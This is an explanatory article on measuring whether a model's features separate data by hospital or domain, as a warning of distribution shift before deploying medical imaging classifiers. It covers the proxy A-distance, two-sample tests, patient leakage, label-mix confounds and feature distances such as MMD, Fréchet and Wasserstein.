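# Measuring whether a model's features separate data by domain, as a warning of distribution shift before deployment

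## What does it mean for a model's features to separate data by domain?

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from the data they were trained on, a change called distribution shift. Most modern models turn each input into a list of numbers. If those numbers can be used to tell where the input came from, the model may do worse at a place that supplied none of its training data. This proposed warning sign can be checked before a model goes into service, and much of the research on it comes from medical imaging.

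Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to find tumour tissue on microscope slides from two hospitals, A and B, and a third hospital, C, now wants to use it. Slides are very large images, so software cuts each one into small patches, and the classifier labels every patch "tumour" or "normal". Hospital C stains its tissue a little differently and uses a different make of scanner. Nobody has checked the classifier on Hospital C's slides yet.

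Each hospital in this example is a domain. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X and labels Y: which images occur, how often, and with what label. A scanner or a public dataset can be a domain too, and a domain that is a place is a site. A and B are the source domains, C the target. (The same hospital a year later can also differ from its former self. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, note that a separate literature studies that case as "concept drift".)

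### Features, probes and boundaries

The classifier's encoder turns a patch x into a vector z of, say, 512 numbers, and a small final part turns z into a tumour score. The vector z is the patch's features, or embedding, and researchers usually read it from the last layer before the output.

In pathology, the encoder is now often a foundation model, which *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes as a vision encoder pre-trained without labels on tens of thousands of slides from many organs and laboratories. Developers commonly freeze the encoder, leaving its weights unchanged, and fit a small classifier to its features. One of the simplest is a linear probe, which computes s = w·z + b from a patch's features z, with weights w and a constant b learned from labelled patches, and classifies the patch as tumour when s is positive. A nearest-neighbour classifier learns no weights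 and instead takes a majority vote among the k labelled patches whose features are closest to those of the new patch.

Nothing obliges the probe to predict tumours. With the same features and the hospital's name as the label, it becomes a domain classifier. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports both kinds side by side, one probe for the biology and one for the medical centre, on the same frozen features. The surface that a domain classifier draws between hospitals in feature space is the domain boundary; for a linear probe it is the flat surface where w·z + b = 0. Domain separability is how well the features tell the hospitals apart, either by the classifier's accuracy on patches held out of its training or by a distance between the two clouds of features. For two hospitals with equal numbers of patches, 50% accuracy means no separation and 100%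 means complete separation. (Papers often rescale the error into a "proxy A-distance", which runs from 0 to 2.)

Pathology features tend to sit near the top of that range. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 models, and the Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that their features predicted the source hospital with accuracies of 88–98%.

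Features that encode the hospital can harm a tumour classifier when the hospital correlates with the label. Suppose hospital A, a cancer centre, supplied most of the tumour patches, and hospital B supplied most of the normal ones. A's stain then predicts "tumour" quite well in the training data. The hospital is a confounder, a factor that affects the image and correlates with the label but isn't part of the task, and a classifier that relies on the stain has learned a shortcut. If hospital C's stain resembles B's, the classifier will tend to label C's tumours as normal. BIFOLD describes a similar case, in which a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because of the hospital it came from. Features that encode the hospital make such a shortcut possible, but they don't show that the final part of the classifier uses it.

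### The scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so a classifier that always answers "normal" gets 50%, even when 95% of patches are normal. When the task is to outline a tumour, the usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.

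The performance drop is the model's score on source data minus its score on target data. Researchers with data from many sites can check whether separability and performance drop are correlated. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with their ranks, so it can reach 1 even if the relationship is curved, as long as one rises whenever the other does. Both range from −1 to 1.

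### Three ways in which hospital C can differ

The joint distribution P(X,Y) factors as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and C can differ from A and B in any of these factors.

**The inputs change.** P(X) differs while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, C's scanner gives the same tissue a bluer tint, but the tint doesn't change whether the tissue is a tumour. This is called covariate shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls it acquisition shift when the scanner or protocol causes it, and population shift when the patients differ, for instance in age or genetics. Jahanifar and colleagues illustrate the scanner case with the same slides scanned on two machines, which produce visibly different colours and different features.

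**The mix of labels changes.** In label shift, also called prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, half of the training patches might contain tumour, but only a tenth of the patches on C's whole slides. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't change, because both depend only on how scores are distributed within each class. Precision, the share of positive results that are correct, does change. If a classifier correctly labels 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones, its precision is 90% when half the patches contain tumour, but only 50% when a tenth do.

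**The relation between input and label changes.** P(Y|X) differs because pathologists at C may label a borderline patch "tumour" where those at A would have labelled it "normal". This is usually called concept shift or annotation shift. Annotators are known to disagree when counting dividing cells and grading prostate cancer. Changes in medical knowledge can also change the labels. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for annotation shift other than relabelling the data or making explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed.

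Data from real hospitals will usually combine these kinds of shift. If hospital C sees patients at an earlier stage of cancer, its tumour cells look different but its normal cells do not. This changes the inputs and quite possibly the relation between inputs and labels.

A batch of slides from C, passed through the encoder, gives features without labels, so it carries information only about P(X). A new scanner changes P(X) and will show up if the encoder preserves whatever the scanner altered. A new mix of labels also changes P(X), because it alters the proportions of tumour-like and normal-like patches, but it shows up more faintly. If 50% of patches are tumour in the source data and 10% are in C, then even with features that identify tumours perfectly, the best possible domain classifier can only guess "source" for each tumour patch and "C" for each normal one, and it will be right 70%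 of the time. A change in the labelling rule, with the images unchanged, leaves no trace in the features.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested shift detection on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They resampled test sets to create shifts of known type and size, then compared reference and test data using either features or the disease classifier's outputs. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected 25% of scanner shifts, while comparing features detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights. But comparing outputs worked much better for shifts in disease prevalence, where comparing features detected fewer than half on average.

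Their results also depended on which encoder supplied the features. Encoders trained without labels detected a change in the ratio of women to men in 85% of trials with 250 chest X-rays, and the disease classifier's own encoder did worse. But a classifier computes its outputs from its own features, so a shift that appears only in another encoder's features cannot change the distribution of those outputs. General-purpose features are better for detecting that C is different, while the deployed model's own features are more relevant to whether the difference can affect its predictions.

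### What the developer holds before deployment

At minimum, the developer has labelled slides from A and B and none from C. The developer can then measure how separable A and B are, and train on one and test on the other. With more source sites, the developer can use leave-one-site-out testing, which trains on all sites but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each site. Patches from one patient have to stay on the same side of every split. Jahanifar and colleagues warn that measured performance is otherwise too high. The same applies to a domain classifier, which could recognise patients instead of hospitals. These results come only from the source sites, so they are informative about C only to the extent that C resembles another draw from the same population of hospitals, and two hospitals provide little information about that population.

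C may instead send a batch of unlabelled slides. The developer can then measure how separable C is from the source sites and examine the classifier's outputs on the slides, including their confidence, but can't measure the performance drop without the correct labels. This is the usual situation in practice. Castro and colleagues point out that data after deployment arrive without labels, which makes performance difficult or impossible to assess. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, try to estimate accuracy from such a batch, with an X-ray classifier at a new hospital as their motivating case. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that people track shifts in the data because labels are absent or late, but that detecting a shift does not show how it affects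 the model.

If C's pathologists label some of the slides, the developer can measure the drop in accuracy directly, within sampling error. A few labels will reveal a collapse at C but miss a modest decline. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper about models for tabular data, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution, to find the smallest accuracy drop that can be distinguished from chance at 95% confidence. With 1,280 labelled samples, that drop is about 4.8 percentage points. The threshold shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 samples from each side it would be about 17 points. The bound is cautious, but it assumes independent samples, and a hundred patches from five patients are far from independent.

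### Different data and worse results

If C separates cleanly from A and B, the domains differ in feature space, but this does not necessarily mean the classifier will do worse at C. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful only if it raises the model's error above its normal level by more than a set tolerance.

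A model's features can separate domains almost perfectly even when its predictions don't change. Let the tumour score be s = w·z + b, and suppose that C's stain moves every feature vector z by the same amount d, so that each score changes by w·d. If d is parallel to the tumour boundary, w·d is zero and no prediction changes, however long d is. A domain classifier still separates C almost perfectly once d is long compared with the spread of the features. If d has the same length but points across the boundary, every score changes and some patches near the threshold change class. The domain classifier is equally accurate in both cases if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Real shifts are less uniform and can also push tumour and normal patches towards each other, which damages the ordering of the scores and therefore the AUROC as well.

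Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, observed something close to this on real slides. They ran a frozen model, PathGen-CLIP, on Camelyon17, a public set of tumour and normal patches from five hospitals. The model labels a patch by comparing its features with those of short text descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. They used sites 1–3 as the reference and treated sites 4 and 5 as new hospitals with different scanners. Half the patches at every site were tumour, so the label mix did not change.

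In the model's features, both new sites were far from the reference sites. A domain classifier's AUROC was near the maximum for both, about double its value on batches from the reference sites. By Mahalanobis distance, which scales a difference by the spread of the data, site 4 was about 130 times as far away as ordinary reference batches, and site 5 about 270 times. The tumour AUROC fell by about 0.25 at site 4 but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at site 5, even though site 5 was more distant. The model's tumour probabilities are consistent with the geometric account, since the two classes overlapped at site 4, with probabilities concentrated closer to 0.5, and stayed well separated at site 5.

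Guan and Zhou drew twenty batches of 5,000 patches from each new site, but this amounts to only two observations, one per hospital. That is enough to refute the rule that separable features mean worse results, but too few to show how often the rule fails or whether separability still makes a drop in performance more likely across many hospitals.

The tumour classifier can also disagree with a new domain's labels when its features don't separate the domains. If C had the same scanner, stain and patients as A, but its pathologists drew the line between tumour and normal in a different place, the best domain classifier would do no better than chance. The tumour classifier would still disagree with C's labels on every patch between the two lines.

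## How is a domain boundary estimated with a classifier?

A developer trains a domain classifier on the encoder's features to estimate the boundary between hospital C and the source hospitals A and B. Training requires no tumour labels, so an unlabelled batch from C is enough.

1. Pass patches from all the hospitals through the same encoder and save the feature vectors from one layer. The preprocessing has to be identical, because the classifier could otherwise pick up on a difference in cropping or compression.
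2. Label each vector by its domain, for example 0 for the source hospitals and 1 for C.
3. Divide the patients into a training group and a test group. All of a patient's patches go with the patient.
4. Draw equal numbers of patches from each domain, and limit how many come from any one patient.
5. Fit a classifier to the training group, usually a linear one such as logistic regression. Use only the training group to rescale the features and choose settings.
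6. Apply the classifier to the test group and record the share of patches it assigns to the wrong domain. This is the held-out error, e.

Schat, Kouw and colleagues (2020), in *The Data Representativeness Criterion*, followed much the same steps with brain MRI. They simulated scans of the same 20 brains on seven scanners, cut the scans into small patches, and compared the first scanner with each of the others. They trained a logistic regression on patches from 15 scans per scanner, used it to classify patches from the remaining five, and repeated this 50 times with new random patches. Because every scanner had the same brains, differences between patients could not explain any separation.

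Some real datasets don't record the hospital, including OpenI, a public set of chest X-rays. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained linear probes on frozen features to predict two fields that reflect how OpenI is organised. They could recover both fields, but they call the result "source-proxy leakage" because nobody has verified that the fields correspond to hospitals.

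### The proxy A-distance

The held-out error is often rescaled into the proxy A-distance:

d = 2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that guesses has e = 0.5 and d = 0, and one that makes no mistakes has d = 2. (An unlucky test set can push e slightly above 0.5 and make d negative, which means the same as zero.)

The formula goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, who wanted a distance between domains for a bound on a classifier's error in the target domain. One natural distance considers every possible region of feature space, finds the region whose probability differs most between the two domains, and doubles that difference. But nobody can compute this reliably from a finite sample. Ben-David and colleagues therefore considered only the regions that some chosen family of classifiers can mark out. For linear classifiers, these are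 the regions on one side of a flat boundary. The resulting A-distance is

d = 2 × max |P_source(R) − P_target(R)|

where R ranges over the allowed regions.

Finding the region R whose probability differs most between the source and the target is a classification problem. Suppose a classifier labels patches inside R "source" and patches outside it "target", and mislabels a share e₁ of source patches and a share e₂ of target patches. Then the probability of R is 1 − e₁ in the source and e₂ in the target, and the difference is 1 − (e₁ + e₂). If e is the average of e₁ and e₂, this equals 1 − 2e, and doubling it gives the formula. The classifier with the smallest average error therefore gives the region with the largest difference.

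Finding the best linear boundary is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues trained a linear classifier and used its error as a stand-in. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) call this stand-in the proxy A-distance in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, where they trained networks to produce features that are uninformative to a domain classifier. They computed it by fitting a linear classifier to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest.

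The proxy tends to be too low, because a fitted classifier is at most as good as the best one in its family. Error on the training patches is biased the other way, often badly. With 512 features and 200 patches, a flat boundary can usually separate the patches perfectly even if someone assigns the hospital labels by coin toss. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a margin of error for distances computed by fitting and scoring on the same sample:

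4√((v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of patches per domain, δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and v measures the flexibility of the classifier family (513 for linear classifiers on 512 features). With 10,000 patches per hospital, the margin is about 2.9, which is larger than the whole scale. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 14 million patches per hospital. Held-out scoring avoids this problem because the classifier is fixed before it is scored on the test patches, so only ordinary sampling error remains.

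The 2006 paper also shows how much the distance between the same two sets of texts depends on the features. Its two domains were financial news and biomedical abstracts. With about 3 million yes-or-no features describing the words, d was 1.796, which corresponds to 95% accuracy. Two different projections of those features down to 200 dimensions gave 0.223 and 0.211, or about 55% accuracy.

### A detectable difference can be small

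The same classifier can also be used to test whether both sets of features could have come from one distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses this use. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than chance, so the number of correct predictions on n independent held-out images follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. The p-value is the probability of getting at least as many correct predictions as the classifier did by guessing at random.

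Suppose the test set has 200 held-out images, each from a different patient. Random guessing would get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of 7, and a classifier must get at least 113 right to be significant at the 5% level. The first two rows below use this test set, and the other two change its size.

| Held-out images | Accuracy | p-value | Proxy A-distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.90 | about 10⁻³³ | 1.60 |
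| 200 | 0.58 | 0.014 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.058 | 0.80 |

An accuracy of 0.58 is statistically significant, but the classifier got only 16 more images right than expected from guessing. Its d of 0.32 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.59. The p-value can't replace d because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. Even a difference too small to matter in practice is significant with 20,000 images, and a fairly large one is not significant with only 20.

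A small batch from C can easily miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists:

power = Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

where ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus ½, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. If the true accuracy is 0.58, 200 held-out images detect the difference 73% of the time and 50 images only 30% of the time.

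It is less clear how large d has to be before it matters. Schat and colleagues note that the scale has no natural point at which two datasets stop being similar. Their alternative compares the classifier's output probabilities with two reference distributions, one for similar datasets and one for dissimilar ones, but the user still has to choose the references. A simple precaution is to also compute d between A and B, and between two random groups of A's patients. If C is no further from A than B is, the d between A and C looks much less alarming.

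The binomial test assumes that the images are independent, but 200 patches from ten patients are not. A permutation test can account for this dependence. The developer shuffles the domain labels, trains and scores the classifier again, and repeats this many times to see what accuracy arises by chance. If b of k shuffles give an error at least as low as the error with the true labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(k + 1). *ADHD classification by a texture analysis of anatomical brain MRI data* used this formula with 100 shuffles, so the smallest p-value it could obtain was 1/101.

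The shuffling has to keep each patient's patches together, so the number of patients limits how small the p-value can be. With three patients from each of two hospitals, there are only 20 ways to assign the patients, and swapping the two hospital names gives the same separation. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/20, or 10%, even with a million patches and perfect accuracy.

Repeating the train-test split makes the accuracy estimate steadier but adds no patients. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* warns that a binomial test greatly overstates significance if it counts repeated cross-validation sets as separate trials.

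### Choices that change the number

A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one finds. Suppose the features of both A and C follow bell-shaped distributions centred on zero in all 512 dimensions, but C's are spread twice as widely. The best flat boundary gets 58% of patches right, so d is again 0.32. C's feature vectors are about twice as long as A's, so a classifier that can use vector length gets nearly all patches right, and d is close to 2. In practice the gap may be smaller. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and saw no significant improvement when they made either more flexible.

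Flexible classifiers also need more training data, which leaves less for testing. Even a linear classifier needs a lot when there are many features. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use a formula for the expected error of a standard linear classifier when both domains have bell-shaped distributions of the same, known spread:

e = Φ(−(Δ/2) / √(1 + 2m/(nΔ²)))

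Here m is the number of features, n is the number of training patches per domain, and Δ is the distance between the two domain averages in standard deviations. With Δ = 2 and 512 features, d would be 1.37 given unlimited training data, 1.26 with 1,000 patches per hospital, and only 0.81 with 100. An encoder with 2,048 features and the same Δ would give a d of 1.04 with 1,000 patches per hospital, so the hospitals would look less separable than with the smaller encoder even though they are equally far apart. Comparisons between encoders should therefore use the same number of patches, and preferably include a check that d has stopped rising as the training set grows.

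The result also depends on which layer the features come from. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer before, so later layers can't recover information about the hospital that an early layer discards. The best possible domain classifier on a late layer therefore can't beat the best possible one on an early layer. A linear classifier can sometimes do better on the late layer, because the network may have rearranged the information into a form that a flat boundary can use. Rescaling the features can also change the result. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (2026) distinguishes the encoder's 512 features from a further projection whose vectors all have length 1. In the example with doubled spread, scaling every vector to length 1 would remove the difference between A and C.

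Some researchers train the domain classifier directly on the images instead of on the encoder's features. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained a ResNet-18 image-recognition network to tell source images from target images, then applied a binomial test to its held-out accuracy. This is a sensible way to detect any change, since the network learns whatever features reveal it. But it is a poor measure of the deployed encoder, which may ignore differences that the new network uses, such as a tint.

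The formula for d doesn't apply to the overall error when there are more than two domains. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a single classifier to tell apart four public datasets of white blood cell images, each from a different imaging setup. Guessing among four datasets gives 25% accuracy, and putting the error of 0.75 into the formula gives −1. Overall accuracy can also hide which domains are alike. If two of four hospitals are indistinguishable from each other and the other two are always identified correctly, the best classifier scores 75%. Computing d for each of the six pairs shows which two hospitals are alike.

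Papers also report different scores, and plain accuracy can be misleading when the domains differ in size. If the test set has 900 patches from A and 100 from C, a classifier that always answers "A" is 90% accurate. This would give d = 1.6, even though the classifier doesn't separate the domains. The formula in the 2010 paper avoids this by averaging the errors within each domain first, so the error to use is one minus the balanced accuracy. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), for example, reports a balanced accuracy of 0.991 for telling apart two public collections of skin-lesion images by their features, which gives d = 1.96.

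AUROC is also unaffected by unequal numbers of examples from the two domains, but it is usually higher than accuracy. For two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, 90% accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of 0.965, and 58% accuracy to 0.61. Using AUROC instead of accuracy in the formula would therefore make d too large.

Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, since a patch assigned to C with 51% probability counts the same as one assigned with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes testing the probabilities directly, because the ratio of the two domains' densities can be computed from them. For detecting a difference, though, the loss from using accuracy may be modest. Ramdas and colleagues found that, for the two bell-shaped distributions they studied, a test based on accuracy is worse than the best possible test by only a constant factor.

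### Images of one patient on both sides of the split

If a patient's patches are in both the training and test groups, the domain classifier can identify the patient instead of the hospital. It could then appear to separate two hospitals even if their patients and equipment do not differ systematically.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* shows how much leakage can inflate accuracy. The researchers gave each person in a set of brain scans a random label, so the labels had no real pattern to learn. The networks were 50% accurate when the researchers split the data by person. Accuracy rose to 95% when they split it by slice, which allowed slices of the same brain to be in both the training and test sets. A domain classifier with 95% accuracy would have a d of 1.8.

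Pathology has the same problem. *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) also used random labels, with features from a pre-trained network, and found an apparent signal when it split the data by tile but not when it split by patient. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 percentage points when tiles from one patient appear in both the training and validation data.

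Some public datasets no longer have patient identifiers, so they can't be properly split by patient. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* used such a dataset of brain scans and searched for near-duplicates instead. It found no exact copies, but 91% of the test slices had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to a training slice.

Shuffling the hospital labels by patient exposes the leak. Each patient's images still share a label, so a classifier can score high on the shuffled labels by recognising patients. If the developer shuffles image by image, one patient's images end up with different labels, and recognising the patient no longer helps. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels then scores at chance, even though the one trained on the real labels benefits from the leak.

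### Different label mixes

A domain classifier can also succeed by detecting disease. In the earlier example, tumour appeared in half of the source patches and a tenth of C's, and the classifier's 70% accuracy corresponds to a d of 0.8. If tumour makes up 90% of A's patches and 10% of B's, the classifier can reach 90% accuracy and a d of 1.6. These differences in the features are real, but they come from the patients or the sampling and would exist even if both hospitals used the same scanner.

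The remedy is to compare the hospitals within one class, using only normal patches and then only tumour patches. Sharma and Tapadiva did this with features from 11 encoders. They first drew 79 images of each of five cell types from each of the four datasets, so that every dataset had the same label mix. A linear classifier still identified the dataset with 99.0–100% accuracy, but the cell type with only 78–97%. When they then classified the dataset within one cell type at a time, the mean accuracy was 99.0%. The label mix therefore can't explain the separation. Recognising patients might explain some of it, because the public datasets don't consistently identify patients and the study split the data by image, so images from one patient could be in both the training and test sets.

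If some classes have too few images to compare separately, the developer can reweight the images instead. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a general version, in which a classifier's weighted accuracy is exactly ½ if the domains differ only in the variable being adjusted for. With 50% tumour in the source and 10% in C, each of C's tumour patches gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each normal patch a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The classifier that only detects tumour gets half of the source patches right and, after weighting, 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5 of C's, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, the level expected by chance.

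Neither method is fully reliable, because the cases within a class can also differ between A and C. If C sees earlier-stage cancers than A, a comparison of tumour patches will still detect a difference in disease. Both methods also require class labels from C, which the developer usually doesn't have before deployment. The tumour classifier's predictions could replace them, but they may be wrong in exactly the cases that matter. Sharma and Tapadiva trained a cell-type classifier on one dataset, using features from the blood-cell encoder DinoBloom-B. When they applied it to another dataset, it labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils, so a comparison of predicted neutrophils would have mixed the two cell types.

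## How can separation be measured without training a classifier?

The developer can also compute a distance directly between two sets of features, such as those from hospital A and hospital C. This requires no classifier, so the developer doesn't have to hold back patches for testing. The common distances respond to different kinds of change, and all of them can be small for two hospitals that a domain classifier separates almost perfectly.

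### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. A function called a kernel scores how similar two feature vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ν²))

It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth ν determines how fast it falls. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared distance as

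MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within C) − 2 × (average similarity between A and C)

If the averages within the hospitals are both 0.5 and the average between them is 0.4, MMD² is 0.2. If A and C have the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the reverse also holds, so given unlimited data MMD responds to any difference at all. (The standard estimate leaves out the comparison of each patch with itself, which removes a bias but can make the result slightly negative.)

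The developer can use the same averages to find where A and C differ. For any point z, the developer subtracts z's average similarity to C's patches from its average similarity to A's. Gretton and colleagues call this difference the witness function. It is high where A's patches are denser and low where C's are.

The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. If ν is tiny, every pair of patches has a similarity near 0, and if it is huge, every pair has a similarity near 1, so the similarities no longer show which patches are alike. The usual compromise is the median rule, which Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017) analyse in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*. They set ν to the square root of half the median squared distance over all pairs of points, so a typical pair has a similarity of about 0.37. In one-dimensional tests, the rule worked well when the two samples differed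 in average, but it made the bandwidth too large when they differed only in spread. The rule can also make the bandwidth too small. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives an example with a different kernel in which the median rule makes MMD² shrink exponentially as the number of features grows.

Some papers use a linear kernel, which is the dot product of the two feature vectors, z·z′. MMD² is then the squared distance between the two domains' average feature vectors, so it misses any other difference between the domains. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) show this in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, using 5,036 stomach-tissue slides from five Korean hospitals. When they subtracted each hospital's average feature vector from its slides' features, the linear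 MMD fell from 35.96 to 0.54, but a nearest-neighbour classifier using 15 neighbours still identified the hospital correctly 71% of the time, down from 91%. Always guessing the largest hospital would have been correct 52% of the time.

### Fréchet distance, Wasserstein distance and central moments

The Fréchet distance summarises each hospital by its average feature vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, use it to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images. The squared distance is

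F² = ‖μ_A − μ_C‖² + Tr(Σ_A + Σ_C − 2(Σ_A Σ_C)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature this becomes

F² = (μ_A − μ_C)² + (σ_A − σ_C)²

If A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and C has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, then F² = 1 + 1 = 2.

Two distributions with the same means and covariances have a Fréchet distance of zero, even if their shapes differ. Gretton and colleagues illustrate MMD with one such pair, a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

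The Fréchet distance also needs a lot of data, because 512 features have 131,328 variances and covariances to estimate. Suppose the features are independent and bell-shaped, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two batches of 10,000 patches from the same hospital would then have an F² of about 13 from sampling error alone. A real shift of two standard deviations in one feature adds only 4, even though it is enough for a linear classifier to get 84% of patches right. The sampling error in F² roughly halves when the batches double in size, so the developer should use batches of the same size for every comparison and compute the distance between two batches from A as a baseline.

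The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance by which one set of points has to move to become the other. For two batches of n patches,

W = minimum over all pairings of (1/n) Σ ‖a_i − c_i‖

With one feature, the best pairing matches the values in sorted order. If A's values are 0, 1 and 2 and C's are 1, 2 and 6, the moves are 1, 1 and 4, and W is their average, 2. Another version averages the squared distances and takes the square root. It equals the Fréchet distance for bell-shaped distributions and is at least as large for other shapes.

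Given unlimited data, the Wasserstein distance is zero only for identical distributions. But with 512 features, even the best pairing of patches between two batches from one hospital leaves the paired patches far apart. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) gives the average squared distance between a patch from A and one from C as 2σ²m + ‖μ_A − μ_C‖², where m is the number of features and σ is the standard deviation of each. With σ = 1, the average is 1,024 if the hospitals have identical distributions and 1,028 if their means differ by two standard deviations. The best pairing lowers both averages, but they remain far from zero. One remedy is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional distances.

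Central moment discrepancy compares each feature's mean and then its central moments, the average powers of its deviation from the mean, usually up to the fifth:

CMD = ‖μ_A − μ_C‖/r + Σ ‖c_k(A) − c_k(C)‖/r^k, for k = 2 to 5

Here c_k is the vector of k-th central moments, one per feature, and r is the range of values that the features can take. This distance can distinguish the bell curve from the Laplace distribution, because their fourth moments are 3 and 6 when both have a variance of 1. It doesn't measure relationships between features. Suppose two bell-shaped features have a correlation of 0.9 at A and −0.9 at C. If their means and spreads are the same at both, the central moment discrepancy is zero, but F² is about 2.3.

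### A shift in one low-variance direction

Suppose 511 of an encoder's features have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 0.01. C's scanner raises the last feature by 0.06 and changes nothing else. The shift is six times that feature's standard deviation, so a threshold halfway between the hospitals' means assigns 99.9% of patches to the correct hospital, and the proxy A-distance is 1.99.

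The shift barely affects the other distances. F² is 0.06², or 0.0036, thousands of times smaller than the sampling error with 10,000 patches. The average squared distance between two patches is about 1,022, whether or not they come from the same hospital. MMD² with the median rule is about 0.000003.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation helps. The shift becomes 6, F² becomes 36, and MMD² rises to about 0.025, which is still small for hospitals that hardly overlap. But rescaling doesn't help if the low-variance direction is a combination of features. Two features might be near-copies of each other, each with a standard deviation of 1, and C's scanner might alter only the small difference between them. A linear classifier can detect this change by subtracting one feature from the other. The Mahalanobis distance between the two hospitals' averages also detects it, because it measures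 the shift relative to the spread in each direction.

Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) show in *A Witness Two-Sample Test* that the best witness function for detecting a difference weights differences by precision, so a difference counts for more where the data vary less. The ordinary MMD witness doesn't apply this weighting.

Classifiers aren't immune either. Using a direction with such a small spread takes very large weights, and many fitting procedures penalise large weights.

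### Comparison with a domain classifier

| Measure | Range | Effect of doubling every feature | Main computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy A-distance | 0 to 2 | None, unless fitting penalises large weights | Training and testing a classifier |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel | 0 to 2 | None, if the median rule sets the bandwidth | Comparing every pair of patches |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0 upwards, no limit | Four times as large | Square root of a matrix |
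| Wasserstein distance | 0 upwards, no limit | Twice as large | Finding the best pairing |
| Central moment discrepancy | 0 up to a limit that depends on the number of features | None, if r doubles too | Averaging powers of each feature |

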